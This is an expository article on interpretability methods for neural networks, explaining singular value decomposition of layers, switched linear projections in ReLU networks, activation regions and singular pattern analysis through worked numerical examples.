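# Decomposing neural network layers into input patterns with singular value decomposition

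## What a layer computes and what singular value decomposition gives

An artificial neural network is a function made of layers. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and the last layer's numbers are the answer, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. Training, rather than a person, sets the numbers that determine what each layer computes, so anyone who wants to know what a middle layer responds to has to work it out afterwards.

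Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard tool of linear algebra, rewrites a matrix as a list of directions, ordered by how much of the matrix each one accounts for. If the matrix describes a layer and the directions lie in the space of the network's inputs, each direction is a pattern that a researcher can display in the same form as an input, such as a picture for an image network.

### Layers and neurons

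A layer consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, sums the results, and adds one more number, its bias. The total is the neuron's *activity*. Collect the incoming numbers in a column vector x, put each neuron's weights in one row of a matrix W, and put the biases in a vector b. The activity of the whole layer is then

v = Wx + b

Convolutional layers, which are common in image networks, fit the same formula. Many of their weights are zero, and groups of neurons share the rest.

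Each neuron then applies an activation function to its activity and passes the result to the next layer. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which maps an activity v to max(v, 0). If the activity is positive, the neuron outputs it unchanged and is called *active*. Otherwise it outputs zero and is called *inactive*. Without an activation function, two layers in a row would compute W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which is another matrix times x plus a constant, so a single layer could do the same.

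### Why single neurons mislead

A layer can spread its information over many neurons, which is called a distributed representation, so studying each neuron separately may not show what the layer detects. Suppose an image contains an amount p of some stripe pattern and an amount q of some curve pattern, and that one neuron's activity is p + q while another's is p − q. High activity in the first neuron could come from stripes or from curves, and we can't tell which from that neuron alone. We can recover both amounts from the two neurons together, because half their sum is p and half their difference is q.

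Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2019), in *Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability*, assume that real networks spread information across neurons. They argue that if each neuron did its own separate job, dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step, would probably not work. The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, since dropout itself could cause a network to spread its information. Still, that possibility is enough to make it risky to interpret neurons one at a time.

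The researcher therefore looks for a few patterns in the input, and the amounts in which each neuron mixes them, instead of one feature per neuron. Szymanski and colleagues treat this as blind source separation, the problem of recovering original signals when only mixtures of them are available. Their method, singular pattern analysis, uses SVD to separate the patterns.

A simple example from outside neural networks shows why a few patterns might be enough. In *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, Shlens (2014) imagines three cameras filming a ball on a spring from odd angles. Each camera records two coordinates, so every frame yields six numbers, and ten minutes at 120 frames a second yields 72,000 sets of six. But the ball moves along a single line, so all six numbers depend on one quantity, its position on that line.

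Two other families of methods address the same problem. *Feature attribution* assigns each component of the input, such as each pixel, a share of a model's output or a measure of its influence on that output. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation are well-known examples. For an image, these methods usually produce one heatmap for the chosen output.

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier or regressor trained on labeled examples to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from a layer's activity. It only tests for a property that a researcher chose beforehand. SVD needs no labels, but the directions it returns are unnamed.

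### The decomposition

Every matrix A, of any shape, has a singular value decomposition

A = UΣHᵀ

The columns of H are the right singular vectors h₁, h₂, …, which are the input directions of A. The columns of U are the left singular vectors u₁, u₂, …, which are the output directions of A. Both sets are orthonormal, meaning that the vectors in each set have length one and are at right angles to each other. Σ is a diagonal matrix holding the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

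Multiplying a vector z by A then comes down to a simple recipe. For each k, measure how much of z lies along hₖ, multiply that amount by σₖ, and send it out along uₖ. Add up the results:

Az = σ₁u₁(h₁ᵀz) + σ₂u₂(h₂ᵀz) + …

Shlens describes the same thing geometrically, as a rotation, a stretch and a second rotation. The stretch removes the component of z along any direction whose singular value is zero.

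Among all vectors of length one, h₁ is the one that A stretches the most, and σ₁ is the length of the output Ah₁. The next direction, h₂, is the most stretched vector at right angles to h₁, and each later direction is the most stretched vector at right angles to all the earlier ones. Surprisingly, the outputs are also at right angles to each other. The blog post *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* explains why: if Ah₁ and Ah₂ were not at right angles, then tilting h₁ slightly towards or away from h₂ would produce a longer output, so h₁ would not be the most stretched vector.

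The *rank* of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, or equivalently the number of independent directions it can produce. Rank alone can overstate how many directions matter, because a matrix may have full rank even when most of its singular values are tiny. The same post gives the example of a 1,024 by 768 weight matrix from a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Its rank is 768, but a much smaller number of singular values dominate.

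Because the terms are ordered from largest singular value to smallest, the sum of the first s terms is the best rank-s approximation to A. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) prove this in *Mathematics of Data Science* for two measures of error. The first is the largest error on any input of length one, which equals σₛ₊₁, the first singular value left out. The second is the square root of the summed squared errors over all entries (the Frobenius norm), which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values left out.

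They try it on a photograph of a garden in Princeton, 1,224 by 1,632 pixels, with each colour channel as a matrix. Ten terms already recover the main features of the scene, along with some striping and smearing. With a hundred terms the picture closely resembles the original. A version with r terms needs (m + n + 1)r numbers in place of mn, which works out at about 1.4% of the original for ten terms and 14% for a hundred. (The book's own figures, under 1% and under 10%, look slightly too low.)

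"Best" here means having the smallest numerical error, not being the most meaningful. A small term can still greatly affect what the network does next.

### A 2×2 example

Take the matrix A with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), and think of it as the weights of a layer with two inputs, two neurons and no biases. Neuron 1 depends only on the first input. Neuron 2 depends on both. The decomposition has two terms:

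| Term | Input direction h | Singular value | Output direction u | σuhᵀ, row by row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 6.71 | (0.32, 0.95) | (1.5, 1.5), (4.5, 4.5) |
| 2 | (0.71, −0.71) | 2.24 | (0.95, −0.32) | (1.5, −1.5), (−0.5, 0.5) |

Adding the two pieces in the last column gives back A exactly. The patterns are "both inputs together", (1, 1), and "the difference between the inputs", (1, −1). Each neuron's weights are a mixture of them:

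- Neuron 1: (3, 0) = 1.5 × (1, 1) + 1.5 × (1, −1)
- Neuron 2: (4, 5) = 4.5 × (1, 1) − 0.5 × (1, −1)

The squared entries of A add up to 50, and so do the squared singular values, 45 + 5. By this measure, the "together" pattern accounts for 90% of the matrix. Keeping only that pattern gives the best single-pattern summary of the layer, but it can still misrepresent individual neurons. Neuron 2's weights would change only slightly, from (4, 5) to (4.5, 4.5). Neuron 1's weights would change from (3, 0) to (1.5, 1.5), so it would appear to weigh both inputs equally when it actually ignores the second.

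Singular value decomposition does not determine the patterns uniquely. Flipping the signs of both uₖ and hₖ leaves their product unchanged, so a pattern and its negative are interchangeable as long as the mixing amounts change sign too. If two singular values are equal, the corresponding pair of directions can also be rotated by any angle within its plane.

### Relation to principal component analysis

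SVD is closely related to principal component analysis (PCA), a common statistical method that goes back to a 1901 paper by Karl Pearson. PCA finds the directions along which a set of data points varies the most. It puts each data point in a column of a matrix, subtracts each row's mean from that row, and takes the SVD. The left singular vectors are the principal components, and with n data points the variance along the kth one is σₖ²/(n − 1).

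PCA is SVD applied to centred data, and the centring can change the result completely. If the columns of the matrix above are two data points, (3, 4) and (0, 5), their mean is (1.5, 4.5), which points exactly along u₁. Subtracting the mean from both points removes the first term of the decomposition and leaves only the second. The only principal component is therefore u₂, which came second without centring.

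This example is contrived, since the mean does not usually line up so perfectly with a singular vector. But when the columns of a matrix have a lot in common, the leading singular vector of the uncentred matrix still tends to reflect what they share rather than how they differ.

SVD also shares some of PCA's weaknesses. PCA assumes that large variance means important structure, which Shlens calls a strong and sometimes incorrect assumption. It also requires its components to be orthogonal, even if the real causes behind the data are not, and orthogonal patterns are not necessarily independent.

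### Which matrix to factorise

Every matrix has an SVD, so "the SVD of a layer" is ambiguous unless we specify which matrix. There are four main candidates.

The *weights* W are the simplest matrix to decompose. After training, they stay the same for every input. Beyond the first layer, however, W acts on the previous layer's outputs, so its input directions are no longer patterns in the network's input.

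The *Jacobian* J, which holds the derivative of each neuron's activity with respect to each component of the network's input, avoids this. Szymanski and colleagues instead factorise a *contribution matrix* V, which splits each neuron's activity for a given input into a share for every input component, so each column of V sums to one neuron's activity.

Finally, a researcher can run many inputs through the network, record the activations in a matrix, and factorise it. Neuroscientists do the same with recordings from living brains. *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (2023) applies PCA to a matrix of firing rates with one row per neuron and one column per reaching movement. The left singular vectors of such a matrix show which neurons tend to fire together. They are patterns over neurons, so finding a pattern in the input takes a further step.

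| Matrix | Rows | Columns | Depends on | Patterns in the network's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights W | Neurons | Outputs of the previous layer | Training only | Right singular vectors, first layer only |
| Jacobian J | Neurons | Input components | One input | Right singular vectors |
| Contribution matrix V | Input components | Neurons | One input | Left singular vectors |
| Recorded activations | Neurons | Recorded inputs | The chosen set of inputs | None directly |

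With inputs as column vectors, neurons correspond to the rows of J and the columns of V, so the input patterns are right singular vectors of J but left singular vectors of V. Szymanski and colleagues write inputs as row vectors, so several of their formulas look transposed by comparison. Textbooks usually write V for the matrix of right singular vectors, but here that matrix is H, and V denotes contributions.

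The choice of matrix can change even the number of patterns. Suppose the two-neuron layer from earlier receives the input (5, −4). Neuron 1 has activity 15, and neuron 2 has activity 4 × 5 − 5 × 4 = 0. The contribution matrix divides each neuron's activity among the inputs, so neuron 2's column is all zeros. The matrix therefore has rank one and yields a single pattern. The Jacobian of this layer is A for every input, and it still has rank two because neuron 2's activity would change as soon as either input did.

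## Writing a layer as a linear map that depends on the input

A network with only one layer has the same Jacobian for every input. With a second layer, the Jacobian depends on the input, because the input determines which neurons between the layers are active. For a given input, each ReLU multiplies its number by one or zero, which is a linear operation. The whole network, however deep, therefore acts on that input by multiplying it by a single matrix and adding a single constant vector.

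For one neuron, the result is

v = ŵᵀx + b̂

Szymanski and colleagues call this a *switched linear projection*. The vector ŵ is the neuron's *switched weight*, which has one entry per component of the network's input, however deep the neuron is. The number b̂ is the neuron's *switched bias*. They are called "switched" because both can change whenever a neuron in an earlier layer turns on or off.

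### An example network

Take a network with two inputs and three hidden neurons, whose activities are

- a₁ = x₁
- a₂ = x₂ + 1
- a₃ = 1 − x₁ − x₂

Each hidden neuron applies a ReLU, written r. The layer we want to study has two neurons:

- n₁ = 2r(a₁) + r(a₂) + 5r(a₃)
- n₂ = r(a₁) − 2r(a₂) + 3r(a₃)

At the input x = (2, 1), the hidden activities are 2, 2 and −2. The third neuron is inactive, so it contributes nothing and we can delete it. The other two pass their activities on unchanged, so we can delete their ReLUs as well. The rest is ordinary algebra:

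- n₁ = 2x₁ + (x₂ + 1) = 2x₁ + x₂ + 1
- n₂ = x₁ − 2(x₂ + 1) = x₁ − 2x₂ − 2

The switched weight of n₁ is therefore (2, 1) and its switched bias is 1. If the input moves to (0.2, 0.2), the third hidden neuron switches on with activity 0.6, which adds 5(1 − x₁ − x₂) to n₁ and 3(1 − x₁ − x₂) to n₂.

| Input | Active hidden neurons | n₁: ŵ, b̂, activity | n₂: ŵ, b̂, activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | a₁, a₂ | (2, 1), 1, 6 | (1, −2), −2, −2 |
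| (0.2, 0.2) | a₁, a₂, a₃ | (−3, −4), 6, 4.6 | (−2, −5), 1, −0.4 |

Increasing x₁ or x₂ raises n₁ at the first input but lowers it at the second, so the behavior at (2, 1) doesn't show that n₁ is generally more active for larger inputs. The first map also predicts an activity of 1.6 at the second input, where the true value is 4.6.

### The general formula

Recording the switches in matrices helps with deeper networks. Let Dₗ be the diagonal matrix whose entry for each neuron in layer l is 1 if the neuron is active at this input and 0 if it isn't. Applying ReLU to the layer's activities vₗ then gives Dₗvₗ. In the example at (2, 1), D₁ has the diagonal (1, 1, 0).

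The activity of the third layer of a network is

v₃ = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Multiplying out the brackets separates the part that multiplies x from the part that doesn't:

v₃ = (W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁)x + (W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃)

Each row of the first bracket is the switched weight of one neuron, and each entry of the second is a switched bias. Adding layers makes the products longer. Szymanski and colleagues prove that this form holds for any neuron at any depth. They use the same substitution, working down to the network's input and replacing each ReLU with its own input times a step function that is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise.

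(The formula in their paper leaves the last hidden layer's biases unswitched. That looks like a typo. In the example, it would make n₁'s switched bias 6 instead of 1 at the input (2, 1), and the activity would come out as 11.)

All of this is exact, but it doesn't make the network simpler, because we have to run the network on x before we know which entries of the D matrices are 1. Inactive neurons contribute nothing to the sum, but the map would be different if they were active, and what in the input switches them off is a separate question.

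### The switched weight is the gradient

A small enough change in x doesn't flip any switch, so ŵ and b̂ stay constant and the derivative of the neuron's activity with respect to the input is exactly ŵ. The switched weights of a layer's neurons are therefore the rows of its Jacobian J(x). This makes the projection easy to compute, because any library with automatic differentiation can return ŵ, and subtracting ŵᵀx from the activity gives b̂.

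The one exception is when a hidden neuron's activity is exactly zero. The gradient doesn't exist there, because a tiny step one way switches the neuron on and a tiny step the other way switches it off. This happens to a₃ at the input (1, 0), where n₁ has the switched weight (2, 1) on one side and (−3, −4) on the other. Both maps give n₁ = 3 at (1, 0), so its activity is continuous there even though its weights jump. Since a neuron with zero activity counts as inactive, the formula gives (2, 1).

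### Convolution, pooling and skip connections

The same method works for convolutional layers. Pooling layers, which shrink an image by summarising small groups of neurons, need a slight change. Max pooling passes on only the largest output in each group. Szymanski and colleagues count the other neurons as inactive, whatever their activity, because their outputs don't affect later layers.

In *Mad Max*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) write max pooling as a matrix P(x) in which each row has a single 1, at the position of the largest value in its group. If a group of two neurons has outputs 3 and 5, the row is (0, 1). Average pooling uses a fixed matrix, with the row (0.5, 0.5) for the same group. A block of convolution, ReLU and max pooling multiplies its input by PDC, where C is the matrix of convolution weights and D is the ReLU's matrix. The matrix for a stack of blocks is the product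 of the blocks' matrices.

Residual networks add a skip connection to each layer, a route around the ReLU. In the simplest case, this changes the factor for one layer from DC to DC + S, where S is the matrix of the skip connection. Multiplying out several such factors gives a sum over every route through the network, so Balestriero and Baraniuk interpret a residual network as a combination of convolutional networks of many depths that share their weights. They also point to evidence that without skip connections the product tends towards the zero matrix as the number of layers grows. Its singular values would then also tend to zero, which affects any attempt to factorise it.

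Their theory comes from splines, which are functions made by joining simple pieces. A ReLU neuron outputs the larger of two affine (linear plus a constant) functions, zero and wᵀx + b. A network is a composition of such maxima, so for a given input it computes A(x)x + B(x), which is the switched projection in other notation. The identity was therefore not new in 2019. The theory is still in use, and *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) includes a review of it.

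Balestriero and Baraniuk also suggest reading each row of the final layer's map as a template for one class. The class score is the inner product of the template with the input, plus a constant. Each region of the input space has its own set of templates.

### ReLU networks with biases

When a network has biases, its output differs from J(x)x. At (2, 1), the example network has J(x)x = (5, 0), while the true activities are 6 and −2. The weighted inputs to n₂, 2 and −2, cancel, so its entire activity comes from the switched bias, which a picture of ŵ alone would not show.

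The switched bias also changes with the input. Neurons n₁ and n₂ have no biases of their own, so their switched biases come from the hidden neurons. For n₁, the switched bias grows from 1 to 6 when a₃ switches on.

Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, measured the total switched bias, which they call the net bias, in networks that take a noisy photograph and output a clean one. Each row of such a network's Jacobian holds the weights it applies to the noisy pixels to produce one clean pixel. At noise levels inside the training range, the net bias was small, so the linear part accounted for most of the output. Outside that range, the net bias grew very rapidly and output quality fell sharply.

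That correlation doesn't prove that the biases caused the failure, so they removed every additive constant from the networks and retrained them. In one example, they trained on noise with a standard deviation of at most 10 (pixel values run to 255) and tested at 90. The standard network did badly, while the bias-free one performed as well as the best methods of the time. They found the same pattern across four architectures. This is good evidence that biases cause the failure in denoising, but weak evidence about classifiers, whose outputs need not change in proportion to brightness or contrast.

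### ReLU networks without biases

Without biases, the second bracket in the general formula is zero, and J(x)x equals the output exactly. Wang, Mohamed and colleagues (2016) start from this case in *Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with the Extended Data Jacobian Matrix*. They set the rows of the weight matrices that belong to inactive neurons to zero, multiply the matrices together, and show that the product is the gradient of the outputs with respect to the inputs. They call this product the data Jacobian matrix, and then stack such matrices from many inputs. Their equation "output = Jacobian times input" holds for the networks they write down, but fails if those networks have biases.

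Multiplying the input to a bias-free network by a positive number multiplies every activity in the network by the same number. No activity changes sign, so no switch changes, and the map at x also holds at every positive multiple of x. Mohan and colleagues prove that f(αx) = αf(x) for any α ≥ 0.

We can check this by deleting the constants from the example network, so that a₂ = x₂ and a₃ = −x₁ − x₂. At (2, 1) the layer's activities are 5 and 0, and at (0.2, 0.1) they are 0.5 and 0. In the original network, shrinking the input (2, 1) to less than a third of its size switches a₃ on, because x₁ + x₂ drops below 1.

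Researchers still design denoisers without biases. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) bases a more modern architecture on the same scaling argument.

### Smooth activation functions

Many networks use curved activation functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which flattens out towards 1 for large inputs. These functions have no clear on and off states. Szymanski and colleagues extend their definition to them by keeping the gradient as ŵ and defining b̂ as the remainder, v − ŵᵀx, so v = ŵᵀx + b̂ holds at x by construction. But the linear expression is now a tangent, which generally matches a curved function only at the point where it touches.

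The leftover b̂ can be most of the activity, even in a network without biases. Suppose a neuron receives tanh(x) from a network with a single input x and no biases. At x = 2 its activity is 0.96 and the gradient is 0.07, so the linear part contributes 0.14 and b̂ contributes the other 0.82. At x = 3, the tangent line from x = 2 gives 1.03, although tanh never exceeds 1. For smooth activations, b̂ therefore mixes real biases with the effect of curvature, and we can't separate the two from b̂ alone.

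Balestriero and Baraniuk instead approximate the smooth function with many straight pieces. The approximation can be as close as we like, but a closer one needs more pieces, each covering less of the input space.

A third option keeps the true function but treats each switch as partly on. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes a later extension of the spline theory that averages the available affine maps, weighted by probability. For example, the activation function Swish outputs v/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). At v = 2 it acts as a switch that is 88% on, and 0.88 × 2 gives the output, 1.76, with no remainder. Using the gradient at the same point, 1.09, leaves a remainder of −0.42. Both descriptions reproduce the output, so "the linear map at x" is ambiguous for smooth networks in a way that it isn't for ReLU networks.

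### Switching by the input itself

In a ReLU network, the switches depend on the results of earlier layers. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, designed a network in which they depend only on the input. It reads text one character at a time, carries a list of numbers h (its hidden state) from each step to the next, and predicts the next character. It has no activation functions in this recurrence. Instead, every character of the alphabet has its own matrix and its own bias vector, and each step applies the pair that belongs to the current character:

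new h = W(character) × old h + b(character)

If W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the matrices for the first three characters of a text, and h₀ is the starting state, then the state after three steps is

h₃ = b₃ + W₃b₂ + W₃W₂b₁ + W₃W₂W₁h₀

Each character's contribution is its bias vector, transformed by the matrices of the characters that follow it. The contributions add up exactly, and none of them depends on what came earlier in the text. The bias is the source of these contributions, whereas in the denoisers it was a nuisance that researchers could remove.

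Foerster and colleagues illustrate this with the text "annual reve". The network would predict "r" next from "reve" alone, as in "reverse". The summed contributions of the characters in "annual" change the prediction to "n", as in "revenue".

Surprisingly, the network performed about as well as three standard recurrent networks on a small task, despite having no activation functions. With about 1.3 million parameters, it needed 1.58 bits per character on Wikipedia text (lower is better), against 1.59 for the standard networks. A linear network without the switching needed 3.1, so the good result depends nearly entirely on the switching. The switching network did less well on a larger dataset, the Billion Word Benchmark, with 1.36 bits against 1.1 for a standard network of similar size. These comparisons date from 2016, and transformers have since largely displaced the standard architectures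 tested in language modelling.

### How far one map holds

The switched weight of a ReLU neuron stays the same until some earlier neuron switches. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) defines an *activation region* as the set of inputs that share the same combination of active and inactive neurons. Activation regions are convex, so if two inputs are in the same region, every input on the straight line between them is also in that region.

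A *linear region* is a connected set of inputs across which the network's gradient doesn't jump. Linear regions usually coincide with activation regions, and many papers treat them as the same thing, but several activation regions can form one linear region. For example, while every neuron in one layer is off, neurons in earlier layers can switch on or off without changing the output.

With H hidden neurons, there are at most 2ᴴ combinations of switches. Only seven of the eight possible combinations occur in the example network. If a₁ and a₂ are both inactive, x₁ is at most 0 and x₂ is at most −1, so a₃ is at least 2 and must be active. The lines x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1 and x₁ + x₂ = 1 cut the plane into seven pieces, one for each combination that occurs. The input (0.2, 0.2) lies in the triangle in the middle, and (2, 1) lies in an unbounded piece next to it.

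In deeper layers, the boundaries bend. If n₂ fed another ReLU, that ReLU's boundary would be where n₂ = 0. This is the line x₁ − 2x₂ = 2 in the piece that contains (2, 1), and the line 2x₁ + 5x₂ = 1 inside the triangle. The two lines meet at (4/3, −1/3), which is on the boundary where a₃ switches.

*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives a formula for the distance from an input to the nearest boundary. The distance is the smallest ratio, across all hidden neurons, of the absolute value of a neuron's activity to the length of its gradient. At (2, 1), this ratio is 2, 2 and 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 for the three neurons. The switched weights of n₁ and n₂ therefore apply to every input within 1.41 of (2, 1), and the nearest point where they stop applying is (1, 0).

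In real networks the distances are much smaller. Hanin and Rolnick trained small fully connected networks on MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and measured the distance at 10,000 random points. Throughout training, the average stayed roughly between 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of neurons. For a network with 192 neurons, that is between 0.002 and 0.008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a total change of less than 1% of one pixel's range, in the right direction, would typically be enough to leave the region. If the same scaling held for networks with millions of neurons, their regions would be far smaller still, but the experiments don't cover networks of that size or convolutional ones.

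However, there are far fewer regions than there could be. Hanin and Rolnick's other 2019 paper counts them on two-dimensional planes through the MNIST input space. The number starts at about half the square of the number of neurons and changes little over 20 rounds of training. For a network with 60 neurons, this is around 1,800 regions, compared with 2⁶⁰ possible switch combinations.

### Whether neighbouring maps are similar

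If the regions are tiny, neighbouring regions must have similar maps for a switched weight to be informative about a reasonable range of inputs. Black and colleagues argue that they usually do, because two regions that share a boundary differ in the state of only one neuron.

When one neuron switches on, the Jacobian changes by a rank-one matrix, the outer product of the neuron's effects on the layer's neurons and its own switched weight. This change can be large. In the example, a₃ has the weight (−1, −1) and affects n₁ with strength 5, so n₁'s weight changes by (−5, −5), enough to reverse both signs. Black and colleagues' argument depends on their stated assumption that no neuron has unusually large weights. The example network deliberately violates this assumption.

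Regions also have many neighbours. Gaines and Bi (2026) prove in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that the average number of neighbours per region in a fully connected network is at most twice the number of inputs, regardless of depth and width. The example network has a limit of 4 and an average of 18/7, or about 2.6. For a network that takes MNIST images, the limit is 1,568. In their experiments, the average quickly approached the limit as networks grew, and regions containing data tended to have more neighbours than empty ones.

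Evidence from trained networks is mildly encouraging. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2022 analysis that found many linear regions are redundant because nearby regions have similar affine functions. Black and colleagues tested a related idea on the image classifier InceptionV1 and the language model GPT2-small. They described each activation by its list of on and off switches and grouped activations with similar lists. In GPT2-small, many groups had a recognisable meaning, such as decimal points in numbers. In InceptionV1, they found more boundaries per unit of distance between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was statistically significant but small, and absent in an untrained network.

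They had also expected that scaling up a hidden layer's activations would change the predicted class where the boundaries were dense. This was only partly true, as the class often changed where there were few boundaries. A linear map's output changes with its input, so the predicted class can change even over a long stretch where the map stays the same.

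## Computing the singular patterns of a layer

Singular pattern analysis (SPA) handles one layer and one input at a time, in six steps:

1. Run the network on the input x and record the activity v of every neuron in the layer.
2. Compute the switched weight ŵ of every neuron, which is the gradient of its activity.
3. For each neuron, find c, the point nearest to x at which the neuron's linear map gives zero.
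4. Multiply each entry of x − c by the matching entry of ŵ. The resulting vector is the neuron's *input component decomposition* (ICD).
5. Put the ICD vectors side by side, one column per neuron, to form the contribution matrix V.
6. Take the SVD, V = UΣHᵀ.

Most of what is unusual about SPA comes from steps 3 and 4, which determine what the SVD has to work with.

### Splitting one neuron's activity among the inputs

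If we divide a neuron's activity by crediting each input with its value times its switched weight, ŵⱼxⱼ, we leave out the switched bias. In the example network at (2, 1), n₁ has an activity of 6. The two products are 4 and 1, and the remaining 1 is the switched bias, which belongs to neither input.

ICD removes the remainder by measuring the input from a different origin. If c is a point where the neuron's linear map gives zero, then ŵᵀc + b̂ = 0. Subtracting this from v = ŵᵀx + b̂ cancels the bias:

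v = ŵᵀ(x − c)

The contribution of input j is then (xⱼ − cⱼ)ŵⱼ, and the contributions add up to the activity exactly.

Many points would do for c. For n₁, any point on the line 2x₁ + x₂ + 1 = 0 works. Choosing (−0.5, 0) gives contributions of 5 and 1, while choosing (2, −5) gives 0 and 6. Both pairs add up to 6, so a correct total is very weak evidence that the split is sensible. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point with two deliberately poor heatmaps. One spreads a classifier's output evenly over all the pixels and the other assigns all of it to the first pixel, yet both have the correct total.

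Szymanski and colleagues choose the point nearest to x. The shortest route from x to the line runs along ŵ, so c = x + tŵ for some number t. Moving by tŵ changes the activity by t‖ŵ‖², where ‖ŵ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Getting from v to zero therefore takes t = −v/‖ŵ‖², which gives

c = x − vŵ/‖ŵ‖²

For the example network at x = (2, 1), the numbers are:

| | n₁ | n₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Activity v | 6 | −2 |
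| Switched weight ŵ | (2, 1) | (1, −2) |
| Nearest zero point c | (−0.4, −0.2) | (2.4, 0.2) |
| x − c | (2.4, 1.2) | (−0.4, 0.8) |
| ICD vector | (4.8, 1.2) | (−0.4, −1.6) |

The ICD vectors add up to 6 and −2, as they should.

*Switched Linear Projections and Inactive State Sensitivity for Deep Neural Network Interpretability* (Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson, 2019), an earlier version of the SPA paper, already has the point c, which it calls the neuron's centre, and the contributions, but it doesn't use SVD. Szymanski and colleagues concede that pictures of the contributions to active neurons offer nothing beyond existing methods. They instead averaged the x − c vectors of the inactive neurons, giving more weight to neurons that were often active on the training data. This produces a single picture per layer, whereas SPA produces several patterns.

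### Contributions as squared weights

Substituting the formula for c into the contribution gives a simpler expression:

(xⱼ − cⱼ)ŵⱼ = v × ŵⱼ²/‖ŵ‖²

Each input receives a fraction of the activity equal to its squared weight divided by the sum of all the squared weights. For n₁ the squared weights are 4 and 1, so the first input gets 80% of the activity and the second gets 20%. For n₂ it is the other way round. (Montavon and colleagues derive the same split for a single layer and call it the w²-rule.)

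A square can't be negative, so every contribution is zero or has the same sign as the neuron's activity. The signs of the weights and inputs are lost. For example, a neuron with activity 6 has the ICD vector (4.8, 1.2) whether its switched weight is (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) or (−2, −1).

This can be misleading. In n₂, the first input has a weight of +1, so raising x₁ raises the activity. Its value times its weight is +2, yet its ICD contribution is −0.4. This is because x₁ is 2, which is 0.4 below its value of 2.4 in c, and that shortfall accounts for 0.4 of the neuron's negative activity. The number is correct, but reading it as "the first input suppresses this neuron" gets the effect backwards.

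Black pixels also receive contributions. If xⱼ = 0, the product ŵⱼxⱼ is zero, but the ICD contribution still depends on the squared weight. The input x enters the formula only through v and ŵ.

Montavon and colleagues want contributions to a positive output never to be negative. They had in mind functions that measure how much of some object is present in an image, and they assume that no pixel is evidence against the object. This simplification is reasonable for an object detector, but if one pattern raises a hidden neuron's output and another lowers it, we also want to know the negative contributions.

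Step 4 loses the signs when it uses ŵ for the second time. The vectors x − c still have the signs, since each is the switched weight multiplied by a single number. We could factorise those vectors instead, but their entries wouldn't add up to the neurons' activities.

Contributions also depend on the units of the inputs, because what counts as nearest depends on them too. Suppose we record the first input of the example network in units half as large, so that its value doubles from 2 to 4. Its weight in n₁ halves from 2 to 1 to compensate, and the network computes the same thing. But the squared weights are now 1 and 1, so the ICD vector changes from (4.8, 1.2) to (3, 3). Rescaling changes the contributions only when different inputs are scaled by different factors. Image pipelines often do this by dividing each colour channel by its own standard deviation.

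### What the zero point means

The formula for c uses the linear map at x, which may not hold at c. The map holds for every input within 1.41 of x, and the zero point of n₂, (2.4, 0.2), is 0.89 away from x, so n₂ does have zero activity there.

The supposed zero point of n₁ is (−0.4, −0.2), which is 2.68 away from x = (2, 1) and across two boundaries. The hidden neuron a₃ switches on along the way, and a₁ switches off. The real activity of n₁ at that point is 8.8, which is higher than at x. The activity of n₁ is never zero, because it is a sum of three terms that are never negative and never all zero at once. Its lowest value is 2, at the input (0, 1).

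Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, examine this problem in a related attribution method, which also measures contributions from points of zero output, called root points. They show that a root point must lie in the same linear region as the input. Outside that region, the gradient may be so different that there is no bound on the error. They also point out that linear regions can be tiny, as Hanin and Rolnick's measurements suggest, which leaves little room for a valid root point. A neuron's c is therefore probably in a different region from the input, unless the neuron's activity is very close to zero.

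The contributions still add up to v wherever c is, because they use only the map at x. But x − c can no longer be interpreted as the difference between this input and a similar one that leaves the neuron at zero.

Finding the nearest zero of the real neuron would be much harder. Montavon and colleagues note that it takes a slow search that may fail. Sixt and Landgraf list two further reasons Montavon and his coauthors have given for working backwards one layer at a time instead of using the gradient of a whole deep network. Deep networks tend to have noisy gradients even where their outputs are accurate, and a tiny change to the input can change the output greatly, in which case x − c is too small to interpret. ICD replaces the search with a formula, but it still relies on the whole-network gradient, and squaring the weights exaggerates any large, noisy entries in that gradient.

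The point c may not be a possible input. If the two inputs of the example network were pixel brightnesses, (−0.4, −0.2) would be impossible because brightness can't be negative. For inputs with a limited range, Montavon and colleagues use different rules that only consider roots within that range, but ICD has no such restriction.

Another difficulty is that the patterns of a classifier's output layer change when a constant is added to all the class scores, even though this usually has no effect on the classification probabilities. Zero is a natural reference for a hidden ReLU neuron because the neuron switches on there. Class scores usually go through a softmax instead, which converts them to probabilities and depends only on the differences between them. Suppose n₁ and n₂ are class scores, and we add 2 to both biases. The scores become 8 and 0, and the probabilities don't change. But the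 ICD vector of n₁ grows to (6.4, 1.6) and that of n₂ becomes (0, 0), so the layer now has one pattern instead of two.

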